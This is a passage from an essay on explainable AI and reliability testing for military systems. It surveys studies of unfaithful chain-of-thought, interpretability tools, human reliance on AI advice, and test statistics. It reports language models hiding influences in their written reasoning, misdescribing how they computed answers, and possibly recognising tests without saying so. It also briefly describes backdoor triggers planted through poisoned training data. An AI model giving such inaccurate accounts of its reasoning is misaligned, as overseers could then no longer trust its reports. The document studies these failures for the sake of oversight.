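*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argued that people should use models they can read wherever the stakes are high. Rudin reasoned that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it matched in every case it would be an equally good model and nobody would need the original. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, it is wrong in the tenth, and the user can't tell which case that is. She also denied that readable models must be less accurate, writing that the difference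 is often negligible when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements. Her main example was a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record that predicted rearrest about as accurately as a proprietary program used in American courts.

She criticised a DARPA chart that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. Gunning and Aha themselves call the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrated an assumption rather than plotting measurements. By the end of the programme, some teams had found that training a system to produce explanations could improve its performance, which also counts against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

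The philosopher Will Fleisher has since replied to the first argument. Scientists routinely learn from idealised models that leave things out, such as a frictionless slope, and an explanation of a network could help in the same way if it captured the causes that matter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts this standard, under which an explanation can be faithful without recording every calculation. That seems right, but a user who relies on a simplified explanation still needs evidence that it kept the right causes.

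Rudin's argument for interpretable models remains strong for tasks like drone maintenance. It is harder to apply to photographs or free text, where no single pixel or letter means much. Engineers can have a network detect parts of an object and let a readable rule combine them. The operator can then see that the system called a vehicle a tank because it found tracks and a gun barrel, but still can't see how the network detected the gun barrel. The language models that armed forces now want for planning and analysis are even further from being readable.

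### Agents trained by trial and error

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. Explaining one of its moves is harder than explaining why a system gave an image a particular label, because the move may be aimed at a reward many steps later. For example, a drone that turns away from its target may be avoiding a missile battery, saving fuel or making a mistake.

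Druce and colleagues tried to explain the behaviour of an agent that had learned to play Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person. Sometimes it moved towards an enemy and turned down a side path at the last moment, which looked like skilful dodging. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried straight on had the enemy not been there".

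The explanation software produced nothing sensible, and after much debugging the researchers began to suspect that the problem lay in the agent. They tested it by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already covered, and moving the player to other positions. The agent's score collapsed every time, even when the game had become no harder. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because that is in the script and would not know what to do in a different play.

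The search for an explanation revealed that an apparently skilful agent would fail after small changes, which was more useful to know than any explanation the search could have produced. The remedy was more varied training. In another game, the researchers trained agents on 10,000 variants of the environment. One algorithm then coped with 90 percent of new variants, and the algorithm they had used for Amidar coped with 80 percent. If an agent behaves consistently across variants, its behaviour at least has a pattern that an explanation can describe.

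### Why written reasoning can leave things out

Language models seem to avoid these difficulties, since they can write out their reasoning in plain English before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7 percent relied on the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did.

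A model's written reasoning does not record the computation that produced it. The model writes one fragment of a word at a time, using billions of multiplications to compute each fragment from the original request and everything written since. If a staff officer asks which of two roads a convoy should take, and her request includes an email in which her colonel says he prefers the northern one, the email can influence the recommendation directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The model may then write a page about gradients and bridges that would have been just as plausible as an argument for the southern road.

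Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for faithful reasoning. The steps must be relevant, so that changing them would matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on them. The steps must also be complete, meaning they include every critical cause, and they should be sound, although a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. In the convoy example, the page about bridges is incomplete even if every sentence about the bridges is true.

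Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. They traced the model's internal activity and found that it had combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had reached its answer, which was correct, the model described the method a person might use, adding the digits and carrying the one.

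### How often it happens

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planting any bias. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation for one answer compared hemispheres, while its explanation for the other was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The share of pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04 percent for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that different wording may have led a model to use different facts, but they also found traces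 of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

Tests with planted hints give higher rates because they count only cases in which something outside the argument changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 percent for the best. These figures depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

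Young also searched for keywords and found signs of an acknowledged influence in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An officer who reads only the final recommendation may therefore miss an influence that is mentioned in the reasoning.

A military assistant would get much of its information from messages and databases that it retrieves through software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of this on 15 models by planting evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's own message or in a tool's reply. Some of the evidence stated the preference outright, and some was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. For answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning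 recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's own message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Written reasoning is therefore most likely to omit an influence like the colonel's email, if the assistant finds it while searching the headquarters' files. Telling the models to state how each source had shaped their answers narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came in users' own messages.

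Written explanations can still help an observer predict what a model will do in a slightly different case. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of the mistakes in these predictions. A drop from 30 mistakes in 100 predictions to 21, for example, would be a 30 percent reduction.

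But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Within one model family, larger models did better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

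### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's own explanation is incomplete, researchers can try to read its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They had one success with this when they traced how Claude does addition. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a small number of features, which researchers can label by looking at the text that triggers each one.

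*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates activations into sentences and judges each description by how well software can reconstruct the activations from it. As with heat maps, however, a method can pass a reasonable-looking test and still produce a false explanation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a natural language autoencoder whose training started with implausible statements. The system reconstructed the activations almost as well as normal versions did, but 99.3 percent of its statements remained implausible.

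Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools of this kind. An AI agent read a conversation in which a model had behaved oddly, then predicted whether a particular edit to the request would change that behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the tools than from reading the conversation alone. This held for several predicting models, and after considerable effort to get better results from the tools, some of which the same researchers had helped to build. The tools often identified both the relevant feature of the request and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. They had done better in earlier studies, where they helped to find a hidden quirk that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a quirk tends to seem foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually part of the request.

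The edits were more informative. Gemma 3, a Google model, misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An automated investigation with five to 15 such experiments cost one or two dollars.

A military investigator could do the same with the convoy recommendation if she had the exact model and a full record of its inputs. She would delete the colonel's email, run the request 30 times and count how often the model still chose the northern road. A large drop would be good evidence that the email mattered, whatever the written reasoning contained. But she would have to think of the email first, and there are some causes she could not delete. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved as it did because it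 recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning.

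## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a system?

An operator may like, understand and trust a system more because it explains itself, and still accept the same wrong recommendations. Researchers measure different effects of explanations, so these effects are easy to confuse. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides user studies into those that measured task performance, those that tested whether people knew when to trust the model, and those that asked people how much they understood and trusted it.

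DARPA's programme tested explanations on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them with a researcher guiding the session. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, summarised the results in 2021. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Letting people give the system advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car, raised trust much more than explanations alone did.

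In one of the programme's studies, radiologists looked at example scans that software had selected to show how it recognised a collapsed lung. They were then better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the software, which might help a hospital decide where to use it, but this does not by itself mean they made better diagnoses.

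People's opinions of an explanation can also be a poor guide to its effects. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people each decided eight loan applications, with or without an AI's help. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, yet these explanations reduced mental effort and led people to rely on the AI more, particularly when it was right. Explanations that listed an application's important features did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI help did.

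### Beer reviews and law school questions

Many early experiments made explanations look more useful than they were, because the AI was far better at the task than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent of the time with help from an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so using it without people would have been the most accurate option.

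Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Workers who simply copied the AI could not earn the bonuses for judging reviews.

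On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised this to 89 percent, better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation left accuracy at 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

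Some groups of review readers saw better explanations, for which one of the researchers had picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Yet 70 percent of the people who saw these phrases in beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

The book reviews were a partial exception, since people who saw an explanation did somewhat better when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to ignore the AI after it made a few obvious mistakes.

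### A scout with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports a more encouraging result from a military experiment. A simulated robot scouted buildings ahead of a person and declared each one safe or dangerous. The person could walk straight in or first put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the town again. Each participant attempted three missions of eight buildings.

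One version of the robot was always right, and another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's assessment, some also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and some heard what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table gives the results for the 140 people in the analysis, only one of whom was a serving member of the armed forces.

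| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1 to 7) | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | None | 4.3 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| | Confidence | 6.2 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| | Sensor reports | 6.1 | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Always right | None | 6.4 | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| | Confidence | 6.2 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| | Sensor reports | 6.6 | 93% | 93% | 92% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation greatly improved decisions. The robot was wrong about one time in six, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who got no explanation did worse than that, and people who got either kind did better. With the perfect robot, none of the differences between explanations was statistically significant.

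The trust scores are less reassuring. People trusted the faulty robot with explanations about as much as others trusted the perfect one. Wang and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that people trusted it because the explanations made it more useful, but a commander who read only the questionnaires would not have known that one of the robots had a broken camera. People who heard confidence figures also reported that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figures did not show this or identify the faulty part.

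The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Bansal's experiment, everyone who had the AI's help also saw how confident it was, and adding explanations brought no further benefit. The comparison group in Wang's experiment saw no confidence figure, and sensor reports helped no more than such a figure did. Both results would make sense if people benefit mainly from being shown when the system is unsure. Wang's participants could also respond to doubt easily, since putting on the gear was always safe and took only half a minute. An operator deciding whether to fire at an approaching vehicle often has no quick, safe option.

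### Larger samples and newer models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

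Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more than explanations did. In one experiment, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the same set-up was used to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. If so, operators will find it hardest to supervise the systems that outperform them.

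Most of those experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 it had pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations in the 171 results that allowed the comparison. But this time, AI help improved people's performance more when it came with explanations.

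That improvement could have happened without people getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a program is right 90 times in 100, and its explanations persuade an operator to accept ten percentage points more of its recommendations, right and wrong alike. In 100 decisions, she gets nine more right and one more wrong, so her score rises by eight. Yet she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she would score even higher by accepting everything. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and beating the better of the two, and they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

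Experiments with language models suggest that explanations increase reliance partly by persuading people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people a model's answers, which they had no way to verify. Some also saw the model's written reasoning, and others saw an explanation it produced afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

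### Experiments on targeting

Military users may start out distrusting a system. In two experiments described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants tended to reject the software's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations made them less averse to the advice and more thoughtful in evaluating it.

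Explanations that reduce aversion help if people had been refusing sound recommendations. But if people had been holding back because the software had underestimated the danger to civilians, greater acceptance could lead to more civilian deaths. More careful evaluation is a better sign, though it doesn't show that people chose targets more accurately.

Some decisions are too easy for an aid to make a difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments in 2024 for the Australian Army in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Software that labelled objects, for example as people or vehicles, had no significant effect on their choices in simple situations where they trusted their own eyes. This result fits DARPA's finding that people benefit from help only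 when they need it, although labels are not explanations.

### When an explanation is worth checking

James Ryseff, an analyst at RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024) that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. In his view, operators who already know how to find the right answer don't need the explanation, while those who don't know learn only that the AI seems to have worked hard. Ryseff adds that people assume others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and that an AI shows none of the usual signs.

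This leaves out problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Comparing every route to an outpost might take a staff officer an hour. If the software's explanation shows that its route depends on a bridge she knows collapsed yesterday, she can reject the plan in seconds. The explanation helps her because checking it takes much less work than planning the route herself, and because it reveals the mistake.

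An explanation that is quick to read may still fail to reveal mistakes. An operator can see at a glance how much credit engine heat and vehicle shape received, and still not learn that the vehicle is an ambulance. A ten-page chain of reasoning might contain the error, but finding it could take longer than doing the work from scratch. The sensor reports in Wang's experiment were both quick to read and able to reveal mistakes. If the robot reported that a building was safe but its microphone had picked up a hostile conversation, a participant could spot the conflict immediately.

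This also helps to explain why DARPA found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong, while Bansal found that they often made people's decisions worse in those cases. Highlighting the cheerful words in a review gives a reader a reason to agree that it is positive, but no reason to look for a complaint at the end. Bansal and colleagues also highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find the right one.

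Combat makes explanations harder to check. Participants in Bansal's experiment took about a minute over each law school question and were not in danger. An operator who has eight seconds will probably judge the explanation by whether it sounds right. Druce and colleagues concluded from their work for DARPA that designers must tailor explanations closely to the situation, which is difficult in combat because the situation depends partly on what the enemy does.

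In war, people also often don't get the feedback that would teach them which explanations to doubt. Bansal's participants learned whether they were right after every answer, and Wang's found out when they entered the building. A drone operator may never learn who was inside the building she struck. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley imagines a system that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one, which also happens to contain enemy fighters. The operators count the strike as a success, so they trust the system a little more.

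As AI improves, its advice may become harder to check. An article in War on the Rocks describes a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as decisive. A commander given an equally strange plan cannot easily tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken, and an explanation in familiar terms may misrepresent why the plan works.

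### Developers, testers, trainees and investigators

Developers work in far better conditions, since they know the right answer for each test image, can rerun the network as often as they like, and have days to study an odd result. They can use explanations to find hidden triggers. An attacker who tampers with a network's training data can train it to make a particular mistake whenever a certain pattern, such as a patch of colour, appears in an image. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with DARPA, built an explanation tool that produced altered images that contained clues to the trigger, which a person could then test on the network. According to Turek, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

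Explanations can also improve the network itself. A method from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the evidence behind each classification with the evidence the network had relied on in training, and used the comparison to correct doubtful answers. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent in distinguishing aircraft models. The gain was small, but it didn't require anyone to read an explanation under pressure.

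Explanations can give testers ideas about what to test next. If heat maps suggest that a network recognises tanks by the snow around them, testers can run the network on new photographs of tanks on sand and of snow without tanks. The results will show whether the suspicion is right, so the testers do not need to trust the heat maps.

Trainees can use explanations to learn what a system is good at before they depend on it. In an interview with JED (2025), a magazine about electronic warfare, Druce describes how his team tested whether people understood an agent. The team knew what drove the agent's decisions, asked users about it and graded their answers, which is a stronger test than asking users if they felt they understood. Explanations improved these scores and helped people deploy the agent appropriately. In this case, users' trust in the agent rose along with their understanding of it.

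Investigators, too, have time and usually know the outcome. They can treat an explanation as a lead and test it by rerunning the system, as with the colonel's email, so a wrong explanation wastes only a few hours.

### Do operators of weapons need explanations?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) accepts that explanations are valuable to designers and troubleshooters but argues that they do little for the people who use weapons in battle. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows simple rules, and a soldier can use it responsibly if she can predict when it will and won't work, even if she doesn't know why.

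When a learning system selects and attacks targets without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the attack. Its designers could list in advance the reasons it might act on, but Wood expects such a list to be either too long to use or too short to cover the situations the weapon encounters. When a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one may take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training to understand.

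Wood also worries about organisations that put too much faith in explanations. Commanders may assume that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself, or treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, rather than a lack of explanation of how the system worked. He would rather pair each system with a person who knows well how it behaves, as a handler knows a dog.

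Others reply that familiarity with a system is not enough to satisfy the law or ensure accountability. Wood acknowledges that the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of these weapons. Motley argues that officials often cannot oversee a system or hold anyone to account without knowing why it acted, and that developers who don't know why it failed may be unable to stop it from failing again. Carroll, in *Own Domain Awareness*, asks whether commanders can remain accountable for life-and-death decisions when a black box hides the logic behind them.

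Much of this is compatible with Wood's view, since officials usually do their checking before a weapon enters service or after something has gone wrong. The harder disagreement is about the person who approves a strike. The law of war requires her to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt, and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain. She can hardly do either with only a score of 0.90.

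She does need reasons, but mainly about the target, such as what each sensor detected, when, and whether any of them disagreed. Knowing how the network weighed its inputs is less useful to her. Wang's robot gave reasons about the building, and they helped people at the moment of decision, which counts against Wood's claim that explanations have little value at that point. In Wood's favour, those people also entered a series of buildings with the same robot, so they could learn when to doubt it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the robot's reports from the effect of this practice.

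Even governments that accept a duty to understand these systems have not settled how much understanding is enough. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, reports that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are already straining commitments that commanders will understand the AI they use. It attributes the strain to the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and the lack of clear guidelines on the understanding required. People outside the armed forces also face what *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a system that is already opaque. An explanation on an operator's screen may help her to question a strike, but a court or an aid agency cannot examine it unless the armed force releases it.

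## How much testing does it take to show that a system is reliable?

An operator with eight seconds to decide can rarely check the reasons for a machine's output, so she depends on testers having measured beforehand how often it fails and in what conditions. Testers use basic statistics to work out how many runs they need, then run the machine and count the failures.

### 299 crossings without a failure

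Suppose the Army will accept an uncrewed truck only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 river crossings. Let *p* be the truck's true failure rate. If the crossings are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers want a run so long that a truck with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it:

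$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.01 the formula gives 298.07, so the truck must complete 299 crossings without a failure. Testers can then claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. This means that a truck with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 95 percent chance that this truck is good enough.

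| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate. A test that allows one failure needs 473 crossings to support the same claim as 299 crossings without a failure. Testers have to choose between these two tests before they start, because extending the test whenever the truck fails would give an unreliable truck extra chances to pass.

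Engineers do ask for rates like the one in the last line of the table. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lab Manager that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, but builders of safety-critical systems would like one error in a billion. At one trial per second, three billion clean trials would take 95 years. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by trials alone, which is one reason engineers also use mathematical proofs and monitors that check a system while it runs.

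### What a clean record covers

The formula treats every crossing as a random draw from the conditions the truck will meet in service. If testers send the truck across the same ford 299 times in one dry week, they learn a lot about how it crosses that ford in dry weather but almost nothing about how it would cross a river in flood.

A system can also have a high overall success rate and still fail every time in one condition. Motley's article for Brookings describes a hypothetical vision system that is right 90 percent of the time but always fails in poor visibility. That could happen if one test in ten took place in fog and the system made no mistakes in clear air. In a valley with fog on half of all days, the same system would be right only half the time. Testers can guard against this by reporting results for each condition separately, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each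 of ten kinds of weather takes 2,990 runs without a failure, instead of 299 for an overall rate.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, says deployed models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data. Some shifts are abrupt, such as the first snow. Others are slow and easy to miss, as when dirt builds up on a lens, the landscape in satellite pictures changes, or a camera maker's software update slightly alters every image.

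Small changes in conditions can greatly reduce a system's performance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it. The agent that learned to play Amidar failed in the same way.

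A software update can invalidate earlier test results because the new version is a different system. Even retraining a network on exactly the same data can produce a model that behaves differently, since training involves chance. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video, encountered a problem with an update in 2019 and 2020. According to the National Academies, every earlier update to one of its vision models had improved the model's scores, but a new update lowered them, and further testing with more data gave the same result. Operators needed the update immediately, and the team could have assumed that its tests were at fault, but it held the update back. It then found that the company supplying the model had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the new version enough.

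The Maven team caught the problem because it had kept back test images that the company had never seen. A developer who knows the test images can tune the model to them, perhaps without meaning to, and the score then overstates how well the model will do on other images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires this practice in operational tests, in which a system has to do its job in realistic conditions. Testers must keep an independent data set that shares no examples with the developers' sets, and must include conditions that the training data lacked.

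How much testing an update needs is a matter of judgement. The Maven team scaled its tests to the size of the change and usually needed less time to test later versions. This approach is sensible for a new map display, but even a small amount of retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations that the retraining was not meant to affect.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Accuracy in a test can also mislead when real targets are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of hostile vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). It watches a road on which 10,000 vehicles pass, 100 of them hostile.

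| | Flagged | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16 percent, are right. There are so many harmless vehicles that the 5 percent wrongly flagged far outnumber all the hostile ones. If testers had used equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles, 95 percent of the alerts would have been right, and an operator who had trained on that test would expect the same on the road.

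For 90 percent of its alerts on this road to be right, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 940 harmless vehicles. By the formula above, testers would need to show the classifier about 2,800 harmless vehicles without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

A second sensor helps if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. If another classifier of the same quality checked every alert, about 90 true alerts and 25 false ones would remain, so 78 percent would be right. But two cameras pointed at the same farm lorry under a tarpaulin are likely to make the same mistake.

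Developers can also move the threshold at which a classifier raises an alert. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed targets, and a single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. The National Academies point out that the best setting depends on the mission. A system that picks targets for attack may need its alerts to be right even if it misses some targets, while a surveillance system may need to miss as little as possible and leave people to sort out the false alarms.

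Maven's testers measured the share of alerts that were correct (precision) and the share of real objects that the model found (recall). The Pentagon had set no formal requirement for either, so the team and the operators decided together, after test flights and other checks, whether each model was good enough. The testers also had to explain their figures to operators who had never used an AI system.

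Published accuracy figures for image recognition are a poor guide to performance in the field. The National Academies report that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. But ImageNet does not test recognition against an enemy who disguises tanks as lorries, and its mix of objects differs from that on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile.

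### Getting more from limited trials

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends combining many kinds of test because none is sufficient alone. Simulation is the cheapest. Testers can connect the truck's driving software to a simulated world that runs faster than real time and, according to the guidebook, examine the software's behaviour over trillions of scenarios.

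A simulation can test the software only against conditions that the simulation's makers included. If the simulated river never reflects the sun, a trillion crossings will not reveal that glare blinds the truck's depth sensor. The guidebook describes this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

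Testers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality in steps. They first run the software on the truck's own computer to check that it makes decisions in time. Next they put a real truck on a range and feed it simulated threats. Then they test it on a closed track where they control every event, and finally in an exercise with soldiers. Comparing the simulator's predictions with the results on the track shows where the simulator is wrong, but only for conditions that occurred on the track.

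Another way to reduce the number of trials is to choose combinations of conditions systematically. Suppose testers care about weather (clear, rain or smoke), light (day, dusk or night), surface (gravel, mud or snow) and load (empty, half or full). There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, such as smoke with mud, at least once. The 2024 manual lists this method, called combinatorial testing, among the advances that testers should draw on.

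The saving depends on the assumption that most failures come from one condition or a pair of them. Nine runs will probably miss a fault that appears only when smoke, darkness and snow occur together. Nine runs are also too few to measure how often the truck fails, since even nine clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. The testers also have to think of the right conditions, because if they leave glare off the list, no arrangement of the other four will cover it.

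Testers can also look for failures deliberately. Search software varies a scenario, keeps the variations that bring the truck closest to an accident, and varies those again. A related technique searches for the boundary where a small difference, such as a slightly darker road, changes the truck's decision. These methods find faults much faster than random trials do, and developers can then fix them.

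But a search does not measure a failure rate. If it finds 40 failures in 1,000 scenarios, that does not mean the truck fails 4 percent of the time in service, because the software was looking for scenarios that cause failures. A search that finds no failures is also different evidence from 299 random trials without a failure, because the truck may be very reliable or the search may have been poor.

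Many of these methods work best when testers can look inside the model. According to *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, testers rarely have access to the model's code and weights. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) find many methods from AI research inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. This separation protected Maven from a bad update and makes testers harder to fool, but they may know less about where to look for problems.

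If testers cannot cover every condition, the system might still be able to detect an unfamiliar one and signal that it needs help. A simple detector compares the network's internal activity for a new image with its activity for training images, and raises a warning if they differ too much. In 2023 the National Academies wrote that AI models "do not know what they do not know", and concluded that they could not robustly recognise unfamiliar conditions.

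A detector for unusual images may fail because the network has learned to ignore the feature that makes an image unusual. If the network recognises ambulances and troop carriers by hull shape alone, a new vehicle on the same hull will look familiar. The detector's threshold is also hard to set, because a detector sensitive enough to stop a truck before it drives into a flood may also stop it for odd shadows. Detectors therefore need testing too, on examples that their designers have not seen.

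### Why war is a hard case

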